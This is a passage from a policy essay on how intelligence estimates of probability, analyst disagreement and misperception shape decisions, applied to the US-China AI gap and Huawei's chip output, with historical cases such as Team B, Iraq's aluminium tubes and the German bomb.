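Many of these misunderstandings would disappear if analysts wrote a number, such as "40%". The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser, who are among the best-known advocates of doing so, argue with Jennifer Lerner that vague language also lets its author avoid the question on which the decision depends. In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal recommended sending 40,000 more soldiers to Afghanistan because this offered "the best prospect for success", but he didn't say how good that prospect was or whether the improvement would justify sending them. In *War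 and Chance*, Friedman argues that a sound choice sometimes logically requires explicit judgements of probability.

Intelligence agencies have often resisted expressing likelihood in numbers. A 2007 National Intelligence Estimate explained that numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend", and in 2015 the Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts not to use percentages. One worry is that readers will mistake a guess for a measurement and act too boldly. Another is that analysts will judge less well in numbers than in words.

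Friedman and colleagues tested how readers respond to chances given in words or in numbers, using fictional cases about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to a local army. Half of the participants saw the chances in words and half saw percentages, and everyone then rated their support for acting and for waiting on seven-point scales. Among 1,458 members of the public, average support for acting was 0.45 points lower with percentages than with words. Among 208 national security officials it was only 0.10 points lower, which could easily be chance. But in a separate group of 199 officials, who saw only one version of the hostage case, support for acting was 4.52 with percentages and 5.33 with words, while willingness to wait for more information was 4.11 with percentages and 3.14 with words.

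Some of this caution may come from how the researchers converted words into numbers. In that hostage case, one group read that the raid was "unlikely" to hurt civilians, while the other read that it had a 35% chance of hurting them. If the first group took "unlikely" to mean about 16%, as readers usually do, the two groups were weighing different risks. Even so, the experiment does not support the fear that percentages make readers reckless.

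Analysts have more reason to be careful with numbers. In the other experiment, officials and members of the public answered 35 questions, mostly about facts such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Those who answered in percentages were less accurate than those who used a seven-term scale. Officials' error scores were 6 to 14% worse with percentages, depending on how the researchers converted the words into numbers. The cause was overconfidence, as people gave answers closer to 0% or 100% when they could pick any number. Officials who scored better than the median did about equally well in either format, so training might remove much of the problem.

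Readers are overconfident too. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collected over 60,000 judgements from 1,894 officials of more than forty NATO allies and partners. Statements that these officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 58% of the time, and 96% of the officials would have scored better if they had been less certain in every judgement. The bias was similar whether they answered in words or in numbers, and two minutes of training reduced it significantly. However, the officials were answering quick survey questions, not writing reviewed reports, and an earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts found that the analysts were underconfident. Officials who skim an estimate may therefore be more prone to overconfidence than the team that wrote it.

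Friedman also found that officials were especially prone to false positives, meaning they too readily accepted statements as true. If so, officials asked "has China caught up?" may think it more likely that China has caught up than officials asked "is the United States still ahead?" An estimate that discusses both possibilities gives readers some protection against this bias.

Readers given numerical estimates still have to decide what to do when analysts disagree. Before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, the CIA's deputy director put the chance that bin Laden was in the compound at 60% and other analysts put it at 40%, according to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014). President Obama later called it "a 55-45 situation", and in other accounts he treated it as a coin flip. Obama had to decide how much weight each figure deserved,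 even though nobody had misunderstood the wording.

### What the reader stands to lose

Suppose a defence official and a commerce official both read, and believe, an estimate that a rival has a 40% chance of overtaking their country in AI within a year. They agree that this would be a loss of 10 units, in whatever unit they use to compare national interests, and that tighter controls on chip exports would prevent it. They disagree only about how much harm the controls would do. The defence official puts it at 3 units, and the commerce official, who also counts lost sales and retaliation, puts it at 6.

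If they do nothing, the expected loss is 0.4 × 10 = 4 units. The defence official acts, because 3 is less than 4, and the commerce official waits, because 6 is more than 4. In general:

> act if probability × loss > cost of acting, or equivalently if probability > cost of acting ÷ loss

If a defence official acts on any probability above 30% and a commerce official acts only above 60%, they will disagree about whether to act on any estimate between those figures, even though both understand it correctly. An agency that spends another month refining an estimate from 40% to 45% will change neither decision. Revising it to 25% would stop the defence official from acting, while revising it to 65% would lead the commerce official to act.

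A misunderstanding matters when it changes the reader's decision. Under Directive 203, the agency would describe a 40% chance as "unlikely". If the defence official takes that to mean 20%, the expected loss looks like 2 units instead of 4, and the official wrongly decides to wait. The commerce official could make the same mistake without harm, since waiting was the right choice at 40% as well.

The officials could disagree about other quantities too. If controls would only halve the risk, from 40% to 20%, they would reduce the expected loss by 2 units, and neither official should want them. If the commerce official thought that losing the lead would mean a loss of 20 units, the expected loss would be 8, and controls that eliminated the risk would be worth their cost of 6. Capability estimates usually give only the probability, here 40%, so readers have to find the other numbers elsewhere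 or guess them.

Confidence matters for a different decision, whether to find out more before acting. Suppose the defence official could wait a month and then know for certain whether the rival was about to overtake. The official would lose the 3 units only in the 40% of cases where controls were necessary, an average of 1.2. Waiting would save up to 1.8 units compared with imposing controls now, provided that controls still worked a month later. If the 40% rests on two informants, another month of collection might bring the official close to certainty. If it already rests on extensive testing, and the remaining doubt is about a decision the rival's leaders have not yet made, the official will learn very little by waiting.

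### What the reader already believes

Stakes affect what a reader does with a 40% chance. Prior beliefs and motives affect whether the reader accepts the 40% at all.

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), by the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, uses interviews and more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study how leaders and intelligence agencies judge an adversary's long-term intentions. It covers British assessments of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and American assessments of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term. In all three cases, the agencies reasoned mainly from the adversary's military capabilities. Leaders paid more attention to the adversary's behaviour and to their own impressions of its leaders, and they interpreted both according to their existing beliefs.

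Reagan met Mikhail Gorbachev at four summits and came to regard him as almost a friend. By mid-1988 Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, had concluded that Soviet aims had changed, citing the withdrawal from Afghanistan, Gorbachev's political reforms and their personal impressions. The intelligence agencies, which were tracking Soviet forces, didn't revise their joint estimates until mid-1989. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary until 1987, never changed his view of Soviet aims, despite the withdrawal and an arms treaty.

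Carter's advisers split in a similar way. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the more hawkish, was quick to treat Soviet interventions abroad as evidence of expansionist aims. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, thought the Soviets were merely taking opportunities, and still thought so after they invaded Afghanistan.

In April 1938 Britain's military chiefs, who were counting German forces, judged that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. That September Neville Chamberlain came away from talks with Adolf Hitler convinced that Hitler would keep a promise. War began in September 1939, so neither the count of weapons nor Chamberlain's personal impression was a safe guide to what Germany would do.

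Yarhi-Milo argues that people rely on vivid, first-hand information, while agencies rely on what they have the most expertise in measuring. Her study concerns intentions, so it applies to capability estimates only by analogy. Still, a president who has tried an impressive Chinese model, or talked about AI with China's leader, may trust that experience more than a table of test scores. Intentions matter directly when the question is what China would do with a lead.

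Yarhi-Milo also found circular reasoning in American estimates. Analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to project future Soviet forces, then used those projections as evidence of those intentions. Analysts could easily repeat this mistake with AI. An agency might assume that Beijing will race at any cost, project enormous data centres on that basis, and then cite the projected data centres as proof that Beijing is racing.

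None of this shows that officials believed what was convenient for them. Yarhi-Milo found no support for one version of that suspicion, that Weinberger and Vance were simply expressing the interests of the departments they ran. Both men defended their views long after leaving office, though a sceptic could reply that they still had reputations to protect.

Motivated reading is hard to prove, because a sincere prior belief produces much the same behaviour. Friedman and colleagues note that before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, officials gave the impression that they had reliable intelligence about Iraqi weapons, when the judgements depended on circumstantial evidence and questionable informants. Some of these officials may have believed the evidence was strong because they wanted it to be, while others may have known its weaknesses and left them out.

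### One gap, three policies

In 2026 people used similar estimates of the American lead to support three different policies. David Sacks, who most recently put the lead at six to nine months, opposes regulating AI. Axios reported in July that Kimi K3's performance had strengthened his case. The argument is that with a rival so close behind, the United States shouldn't adopt rules that slow its developers down.

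This argument holds only if regulation would use up a significant part of the lead and losing the lead would do more harm than the rules would prevent. How much of the lead regulation would use up depends on the rule. Holding every new model back for 30 days of government testing would shorten a six-month lead by about one month in total, not one month per model, unless it also slowed the research behind the next model. A one-year ban on training larger models could use up the whole lead.

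Anthropic has used the same range to argue for tighter export controls. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Tarun Chhabra, the company's head of national security policy, put the lead at six to nine months on average. Chhabra added that it could have been twice as long, 12 to 18 months, if Chinese companies had not distilled American models.

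Supporting export controls on that basis means assuming that a chip shortage would hold Chinese laboratories back even while they can learn from American models. This is plausible, because a laboratory needs chips to train on the answers it collects and to serve the finished model, and Z.ai reportedly postponed releases after losing access to advanced chips. Chip controls don't stop anyone from sending questions to Claude, a problem Anthropic tackles by closing accounts, millions a week according to Chhabra. The case for controls also assumes that they won't help China in the long run by pushing it to build better chips of its own.

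Sullivan drew a third conclusion from a lead of about six months: staying ahead should not come at the expense of safety. He said that "perhaps the most important race of them all" is avoiding a race to the bottom. His conclusion follows only if adequate precautions would take less time than the lead allows, or if unsafe AI would be worse than losing the lead. Sullivan partly supplied such a premise when he said that guardrails could ultimately help to speed up innovation. If he is right, the trade-off between safety and staying ahead is smaller than Sacks's argument requires. But his claim is about American politics and industry, so measuring Chinese models could not confirm it.

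All three had interests in the matter. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and doesn't sell chips, so export controls would weaken its competitors while companies such as Nvidia lost sales. Sacks is a technology investor and had served an administration that opposes heavy regulation. Sullivan credited the American lead largely to better access to advanced chips, and the administration he served in had introduced the first controls on exporting them in October 2022. Career officials have interests too, since an office that enforces export controls can expect more staff and authority if Congress believes the gap is narrow.

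But these interests don't seem to have distorted their estimates of the gap. Sacks, Chhabra and Sullivan all gave figures between six and nine months, close to what CAISI had measured. They disagreed about what to do, so a more accurate estimate would probably not have led them to agree. They would have learned more from an estimate of how many months a particular rule would delay American developers, or how many chip controls would add to the lead.

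Another way to test such arguments is to change the estimate. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote on 22 July that the lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks" after new models from Moonshot AI and Alibaba. (Chow's newspaper, the South China Morning Post, belongs to Alibaba.) A lead of a few weeks would weaken Sullivan's argument if precautions take months. It would strengthen Sacks's, since even a 30-day delay could then erase the lead. A lead of 18 months would make Sacks's argument much weaker. Someone who then defended light regulation because it had produced such a large lead would show that the narrow gap was never their real reason.

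### What better wording can fix

An agency could rewrite the invented six-month estimate like this:

> On 1 December the rival's best model trailed ours by about six months. It is very likely (80%) that the gap is between three and twelve months, and very unlikely (10%) that it is under three. We have moderate confidence in these figures because we tested the rival's released models ourselves but know of its unreleased model only from two informants. If that model scores as well as they say, we will cut the estimate to about three months.

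The percentages beside the words prevent the kind of misunderstanding that Kent discovered in 1951, and readers who dislike numbers can still use the words. A separate sentence states the level of confidence, as Directive 203 requires, and the reason for it follows. The last paragraph identifies what would change the judgement, as the directive advises. This helps readers decide whether to wait, and makes it harder for those who dislike the estimate to ignore new evidence.

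The estimate includes the 10% chance of a gap under three months because some readers' decisions may depend on that threshold. For example, an executive who would shorten safety testing only if the rival were less than three months behind can use that figure directly. Before writing, an agency can ask its main readers what size of gap would change their decisions. It could also give them the two minutes of training that reduced overconfidence in Friedman's study.

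Some of the missing premises are matters of fact that analysts could also estimate, such as how far chip controls would delay the next Chinese model. Whether a month of extra safety testing is worth a month of the lead is a value judgement, and Directive 203 forbids analysts to shape their work to advocate a policy. However clearly the agency writes, the commerce official who puts the loss from acting at 6 units should still wait when the estimate is 40%, and the defence official who puts it at 3 should still act. Clearer wording would also have made little difference to Weinberger, who knew what the Soviet Union had done and did not think it was evidence of a change.

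## What disagreement among analysts does to policy

Suppose that one analyst puts the rival three months behind and another puts it twelve months behind. An official who wants a single figure averages them and reports 7.5 months. A company that plans four months of safety tests before its next release would conclude that it has 3.5 months to spare, which neither analyst believes. The company would lose its lead during the tests if the first analyst is right, but not if the second is. If both are equally credible, it has a 50% chance of losing its lead, and executives who see only the average would not know this.

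Averaging the estimates also hides why the analysts disagree. They may disagree about a fact, for example if only the first believes an informant who describes a powerful unreleased model. They may agree on the facts but interpret them differently, for example if both have seen the model's high test scores but only the second thinks the laboratory trained it for those tests. Or they may define the gap differently. If the first counts the months since the leader's models had the same coding scores, and the second counts the months since those models could do the same paid work, both may be right.

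A second informant could settle whether the model exists, and a private test could show whether its scores reflect real ability. When analysts disagree over definitions, more intelligence won't resolve the dispute, so the agency has to ask its readers which gap matters to their decision.

### The Team B exercise

In 1976 the CIA let outside critics write their own estimates of Soviet strategic power from the same secret evidence its analysts used. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, had proposed the exercise because its members thought National Intelligence Estimates were underestimating Soviet progress. William Colby, then the director of central intelligence, blocked the proposal in 1975, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, accepted it.

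The fullest official account is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978). Two of the three outside teams worked on technical questions, and the committee found that they and the CIA's analysts learned from each other. The third team, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, examined what the Soviet Union was trying to achieve, and is the one people usually mean by "Team B".

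Pipes's panel and the official analysts disagreed mainly about what the evidence implied. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprints excerpts in which the panel accused the analysts of "mirror-imaging", or expecting Soviet leaders to think as Americans would. Americans regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, so analysts assumed that Moscow wanted its missiles for deterrence. The panel argued that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war, and that the threat might peak as early as 1980 to 1983.

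The panel wrote a separate top-secret report giving its view, and the two sides met to argue over their drafts. The intelligence agencies sent fairly junior specialists to face prominent and articulate opponents. Details then leaked, and the press reported that Team B had turned the official estimate "around 180 degrees". The Senate committee said this was incorrect. In a covering note to the 1976 estimate, the CIA director complained that the leaks had been selective.

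Team B did not change policy at once. President Carter abolished the advisory board and signed an arms treaty with Moscow in 1979. But the panel's argument spread through the Committee on the Present Danger, a group that campaigned against the treaty. Ronald Reagan belonged to the group, and as president he gave Pipes a post on the National Security Council staff and greatly increased military spending. It is hard to say how much of that increase Team B caused, because the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan also pushed American policy in that direction.

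The Senate committee declined to judge which side was right, but later evidence mostly contradicted Team B. In 1983 the CIA concluded that Soviet weapons purchases had barely grown since 1976. Team B had expected about 500 Soviet Backfire bombers by early 1984, but there were 235, according to Anne Cahn, who wrote a history of the episode. Pavel Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) argues that even a theoretical ability to attack American missiles first would probably have brought Moscow no political gains, because the outcome would have been so uncertain and the United States could still have retaliated. The best evidence on Soviet intentions comes from interviews with former Soviet officers and officials in *Soviet Intentions 1965–1985* (1995), by Hines, Mishulovich and Shull. They concluded that American analysts had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated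 how strongly nuclear weapons deterred Soviet leaders.

Some of Team B's criticism of method was valid. Estimates in the 1960s had predicted too few Soviet missiles, and the Senate committee agreed that the 1976 estimate discussed Soviet objectives too briefly to be useful.

### The aluminium tubes

US government analysts disagreed among themselves about Iraq. In 2001 the CIA learned that Iraq was trying to buy up to 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes. CIA analysts concluded that Iraq wanted them for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium for bombs. Analysts at the Department of Energy, which employed most of the government's centrifuge experts, thought the tubes were badly suited to centrifuges and matched those used in an artillery rocket that Iraq already made.

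In the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, most agencies sided with the CIA and cited the tubes as strong evidence that Saddam Hussein had restarted his nuclear programme. The Energy Department disagreed about the tubes but accepted, on other grounds, that the programme had restarted. The State Department's intelligence bureau rejected both claims.

Both dissents were in the key judgements at the front of the estimate, though the Energy Department's was only a sentence in brackets. The detailed technical arguments came much later. A White House official told reporters in 2003 that President Bush and Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, had not read the footnotes in the 90-page estimate. The Washington Post reported that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives read beyond the five-page summary.

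The CIA told the public less about the disagreement. In a declassified paper released that month, it wrote that most specialists thought the tubes were for centrifuges and that "some" thought they were for conventional weapons. Readers could not tell that the "some" included the government's main centrifuge experts. The CIA also claimed that all intelligence experts agreed Iraq was seeking nuclear weapons, which concealed the State Department's dissent.

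Congress authorised war within ten days of the estimate, by 296 votes to 133 in the House and 77 to 23 in the Senate. Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee and had read the full estimate, voted against the authorisation and later cited the estimate's dissents. But many other things influenced the vote, and some members might have supported the war even if every agency had said that the tubes were for rockets.

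On 7 March 2003, international inspectors reported that they had found no evidence that Iraq wanted the tubes for anything except rockets. The invasion began 13 days later. American investigators afterwards found that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear programme. The State Department had therefore been right about both the tubes and the programme, while the Energy Department had been right only about the tubes.

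Officials could not have settled the question simply by trusting the specialists, because two groups of specialists disagreed. The Army's own experts on conventional weapons had advised that the tubes were very unlikely to be for rockets.

### Is China racing for general AI?

On 16 April 2026 two witnesses gave a House committee different accounts of what China wants from AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution testified that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. His evidence was that Beijing's national programmes concentrate on putting AI into factories, hospitals, research and government (Chan 2026). Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute testified that China has "grand ambitions to overtake the United States by 2030". He also cited American intelligence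 agencies, which say the Chinese Communist Party hopes to dominate AI worldwide by that year.

Part of this disagreement is about definitions. A government could seek dominance by building the most robots and getting the world to use its models, without trying to build AGI first. Mahmood warned that China might become desperate enough to nationalise its AI industry and pool its chips and researchers, but did not say that Beijing is already racing for AGI. Early signs included cheap electricity for data centres and vouchers for computing power. Chan's description of the present and Mahmood's warning about the future could both be correct.

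The witnesses were also talking about different people. Chan acknowledged that some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, talk about achieving AGI. An American official worried about a surprise from a Chinese laboratory needs to know what the laboratory wants and what chips it can get, as well as what China's leadership wants.

Mahmood and Chan disagreed about the facts of distillation. Mahmood argued that Chinese AI development is largely founded on copying American models, and that this may explain why China consistently stays a few months behind. Chan replied that distillation can improve models only so much and that Chinese laboratories publish genuine innovations. A steady gap is weak evidence for Mahmood's view, since followers can also keep pace by reading published research and watching which methods succeed. A better test would be whether Chinese models fall further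 behind as American companies get better at blocking distillation, though chip shortages will make the result harder to interpret.

Chan attributed China's focus on adoption partly to Beijing's priorities and partly to shortages of computing power and capital. If shortages are the main reason, Beijing could change its aims once it has more chips. The number of new data centres would be weak evidence of such a change, because AI needs them for everyday use as well as for training. It would be stronger evidence if Beijing took chips from several companies and gave them to a single training project.

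### How many chips can Huawei make?

American export controls on AI chips matter less if China can make enough of its own. Huawei is the main Chinese designer of these chips, and SMIC is its main manufacturer. On 12 June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that Huawei could make just 200,000 AI chips that year. He also warned against "a false sense of security", according to Bloomberg's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025).

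Nvidia gave the administration a much higher figure. In a report that The Wire China obtained, the company estimated that Huawei would sell a million AI chips in 2025, and warned that Huawei's sales would soar if Nvidia stayed out of China. Nvidia did no modelling of its own for the report and took its figures from think tanks, consultants and banks.

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200, a far more powerful chip than any it could sell there before. Bloomberg's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025) cited a person familiar with the discussions, who said that Trump saw less risk in the sale because Huawei already offered comparable systems. Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports* reported that officials had concluded Huawei could make "a few million" of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026,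 but other reports put its plans at 600,000.

Four days later John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China, wrote to the Commerce Department to ask for the evidence. He conceded that Huawei's CloudMatrix system outperforms a comparable Nvidia system, but noted that it needs more than five times as many chips (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). He wanted officials to compare each country's total computing power instead of comparing individual systems, as they had done.

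| Estimate | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Kessler, in Bloomberg | 200,000 in 2025 | chips Huawei could make |
| Nvidia, in The Wire China | 1 million in 2025 | sales |
| SemiAnalysis, in McGuire | 200,000–300,000 in 2025 | finished chips |
| IDC, in The Decoder | about 812,000 in 2025 | shipments in China |
| US officials, in Tom's Hardware | "a few million" in 2026 | 910C chips Huawei could make |
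| Somala and Bye | 1.5 million in 2026 | all Huawei AI chips |
| Institute for Progress, in Feith | 62,000–160,000 in 2026 | equivalents of Nvidia's B300 chip |

Some of these figures differ because they count different things. McGuire reports in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the research firm SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, in 2025, but that a memory shortage would limit it to 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips. Huawei had also illicitly obtained almost three million dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, enough for up to 1.5 million 910C chips, which contain two dies each. The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* reports, citing the market research firm IDC, that Huawei shipped about 812,000 chips in 2025, four times what Kessler thought it could make. The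 TSMC dies may explain how. Kessler may have been right about Chinese factories, but anyone who took the 200,000 as China's total supply would have greatly underestimated it.

The White House's figure for 2026 looks too high. Baptista and Pan, in *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*, cite IDC's count of 572,000 Huawei chips in the first half of the year. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect 1.5 million for the whole year, a quarter of Nvidia's output. They put each chip at about one seventh the power of Nvidia's B300 and conclude that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia.

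In *AI and the American Dream*, David Feith (2026) of the Hudson Institute uses an even lower estimate to argue for tighter controls. He cites the Institute for Progress, which expects Huawei to make only 1 to 2% as much advanced computing power as the United States. Converted to the same units, Somala and Bye's figure is about 214,000 B300 chips, a third above the top of the institute's range. But this disagreement hardly affects the argument about who is ahead. McGuire calculated in December 2025 that Huawei would have only about 5% of Nvidia's computing power even if it made 800,000 chips that year, double the highest public estimate at the time. Huawei then shipped about that many, and the conclusion that it was behind still held.

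The harder dispute is about what the facts imply for exports. Feith thinks that a weak Huawei shows controls are working. In Semafor's *With chip exports, the US-China AI race will go global*, White House officials said that Chinese firms did not yet have products comparable to America's, and that selling H200s would slow Huawei by keeping Chinese buyers dependent on Nvidia's technology. Bloomberg's source had justified the same sale by saying that Huawei's products were already comparable. Different officials may have had different reasons, but if Huawei's strength and its weakness were both treated as reasons for the sale, a better estimate of its output would not have changed the decision.

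Nvidia had an obvious interest in a high estimate, and its credibility has since suffered. Lawmakers from both parties attacked the company's record when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified in December 2026 about chips reaching China, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Yet Nvidia's forecast of a million Huawei sales in 2025 was closer to IDC's count of shipments than Kessler's figure was. Nvidia's mistake was to suggest that Huawei could satisfy world demand, which Nvidia's own figures didn't support.

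### How decision-makers respond to divided advice

Disagreement among analysts can delay decisions when the law or politics demands proof before anyone acts. A tobacco executive wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product", because doubt about the harm of smoking held off regulation. But where leaders already want to act and can do so on their own authority, dissent may come too late or be too weak to slow them down. Disagreement did not delay the Iraq vote, and Moolenaar asked to see the evidence about Huawei only after Trump had approved the H200.

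There is better evidence that people choose the estimate that suits them. In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011) showed members of the American public a fictional scientist with excellent credentials and varied which side of a controversy the scientist took. Participants were much more likely to accept the scientist as an expert if that position fitted their own values. Bush administration officials behaved similarly in 2002 when they repeated the claim about centrifuges and left out the Energy Department's disagreement. The two justifications for selling the H200 are weaker evidence of the same behavior.

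However, the balance of opinion among leaders' advisers also seems to influence policy. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024), in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, studied 2,685 discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. The more hawks dominated a discussion, the more likely the president was to choose a confrontational policy, even after allowing for the president's own views. Presidents choose their advisers, so some of this effect may still reflect what they wanted to hear.

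Planning for the worst case is a third possible response. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, asked American insurance professionals to set premiums for several hazards. The insurers charged more when the probability of a loss was uncertain than when it was known. For floods and hurricanes, they charged even more when experts gave conflicting figures than when the experts agreed on a range, but for fires they charged less when the figures conflicted. So disagreement among experts does not always make people more cautious than other kinds of uncertainty do.

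President Bush reasoned from the worst case in October 2002, when he warned that final proof of Iraq's weapons could come as "a mushroom cloud". Such reasoning can be sensible if the worst outcome is terrible and precautions do little harm, but in Iraq the precaution was a war. Senator Gary Hart made a related objection to Team B, arguing that worst-case analysis is useful but that the president also needs to know what is likely to happen.

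The last claimed effect is hedging, which means choosing a policy that does reasonably well whichever analyst is right. A middle course isn't always a hedge, even when it looks like one, as the H200 decision does. Officials had considered everything from banning AI chip exports to flooding the market, and settled on selling a good chip while holding back the best ones. If Huawei is weak, the H200s give China computing power it could not make itself. McGuire estimated that three million of them would provide more than China could otherwise produce until 2028 or 2029. If Huawei is already strong, a limited supply of older chips may do little to hold it back. China's reaction was also uncertain. Within a week of the announcement, David Sacks said Beijing was rejecting the chips, according to Bloomberg's *China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). The first official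 confirmation that any had shipped came in July 2026, according to Legis1.

The public also has trouble telling how divided experts are. *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) reports that participants who read a comment from an economist on each side perceived less agreement among economists, even when they also saw figures showing that nearly all agreed. An agency that publishes a dissent should therefore state who supports it and what expertise they have, since readers may otherwise assume an even split.

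### Ways of presenting disagreement

American agencies already record dissents in joint estimates, and the Senate committee that examined Team B wanted them to give the assumptions, evidence and reasoning behind each view. But most decision-makers either didn't read the dissents in the Iraq estimate or weren't persuaded by them. An agency could make a dissent harder to ignore by stating beside the main judgement what would follow if the dissenters were right. This wouldn't help readers who get only a declassified summary that omits the dissent.

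Agencies could instead send decision-makers separate estimates. This would avoid the compromises of joint drafting, and no one could reduce the State Department's view to a box. But readers would have to compare the estimates without help, and a busy or partisan reader may just pick one. Estimates of Huawei's output circulated in roughly this way in 2025, and each side in the export debate had figures to quote.

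Competing teams are a stronger version of the same idea, because each team has to answer the other. The Senate committee supported the principle but found that the choice of members had predetermined the result of the Team B exercise on Soviet objectives. Militarist Monitor's *Team B Strategic Objectives Panel* quotes Paul Warnke, a former head of the American arms control agency, as arguing that outside experts might usefully evaluate capabilities, but that an independent analysis of objectives was never likely to work. The better results of the two technical teams fit that view. For AI, competing teams would probably be more useful for estimating Huawei's output than Beijing's aims. An agency that did want competing estimates of aims would need people like both Chan and Mahmood on each team.

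Averaging has a better record than the invented example of 7.5 months suggests. In forecasting tournaments that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015, combined forecasts regularly beat most of the individuals who contributed to them. Averaging is useful when analysts give probabilities for the same precise question. Suppose the first analyst sees an 80% chance that the gap is under four months and the second sees a 4% chance. The average is 42%, so a company planning four months of tests would know that it may well lose its lead.

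Someone has to decide how much weight each analyst gets. In 2002 most US intelligence agencies believed Iraq's aluminium tubes were meant for centrifuges, so giving every agency an equal vote would have favoured the wrong answer. Analysts who rely on the same sources also tend to make the same mistakes. Nvidia cited consultants, so a reader who treated its estimate and theirs as independent would count some of the evidence twice.

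Finally, analysts can name the evidence that would settle their dispute and then try to get it. The inspectors did this with the tubes. Specialists can do it with Huawei's chips by opening them up to see who made the parts. The firm TechInsights did so in 2025 and found components from TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix in the 910C. From this, the government can learn whether large shipments reflect growing Chinese production or a stockpile that will run out.

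Some disputes have no such test available. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg and colleagues asked people who were worried about an AI catastrophe and people who were sceptical to find questions whose answers would change their minds. After weeks of work, the groups' median estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 were 20% and 0.12%, almost as far apart as when they started. Much of their disagreement was about the longer-term future, which no evidence available in the next few years could settle. A dispute about what Beijing would do with a decisive lead in AI may be similar. Even when a test exists, an agency may have to keep it secret, because a rival who knows what the analysts are looking for can hide it or fake it.

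## How rivals have been misjudged in technology races

A misperception is a false belief about a rival's capabilities or intentions that affects how a government acts. In a technology race, a government can overrate or underrate a rival's capability or hostility, and it can be right about one while being badly wrong about the other.

### Spirals and deterrence

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis explained why hostility is hard to judge by comparing two models of how states come into conflict. In the spiral model, neither state wants to attack. One builds weapons to protect itself, and the other sees that those weapons could hit it and builds its own. The first state knows its weapons are defensive and assumes the rival knows this too, so it takes the rival's response as proof of aggression and builds more. In the deterrence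 model, one state does want to expand, and it acts when it believes others are too weak or timid to resist.

These models call for opposite policies. Reassurance can stop a spiral but may encourage an aggressor, while the threats and new weapons that can stop an aggressor make a spiral worse. Jervis thought that the First World War fitted the spiral model fairly well and the Second World War the deterrence model. But the same behaviour often fits both. For example, China might double its data centres because it plans to dominate others or because it fears that others will dominate it.

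| Error | Likely result | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Overrating capability | Money and risks spent on racing a rival who is far behind | Better evidence of what the rival has, given to the people who decide |
| Underrating capability | Surprise, then hurried decisions | Earlier collection, and defences that work even if the estimate is wrong |
| Overrating hostility | A spiral | Reassurance, and limits that the rival can check |
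| Underrating hostility | The rival sees an opportunity | Defences and credible threats |

A better capability estimate directly helps only with errors about capability. It could make a spiral worse if an official who already overestimates the rival's hostility learns that the rival is closer than anyone thought.

### The German bomb

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission, and physicists who had fled the Nazis feared that Germany would use it to make a bomb. In a letter dated August 1939, Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt of the danger and noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium from Czechoslovak mines. In 1942 James Conant, one of the scientists in charge of the American effort, thought the Germans might be as much as a year ahead.

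The German army concluded in early 1942 that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and German physicists continued a modest research programme. In the spring of 1945 they were still trying to get a reactor to sustain a chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team had achieved in Chicago in December 1942. The American project employed well over 100,000 people at its peak.

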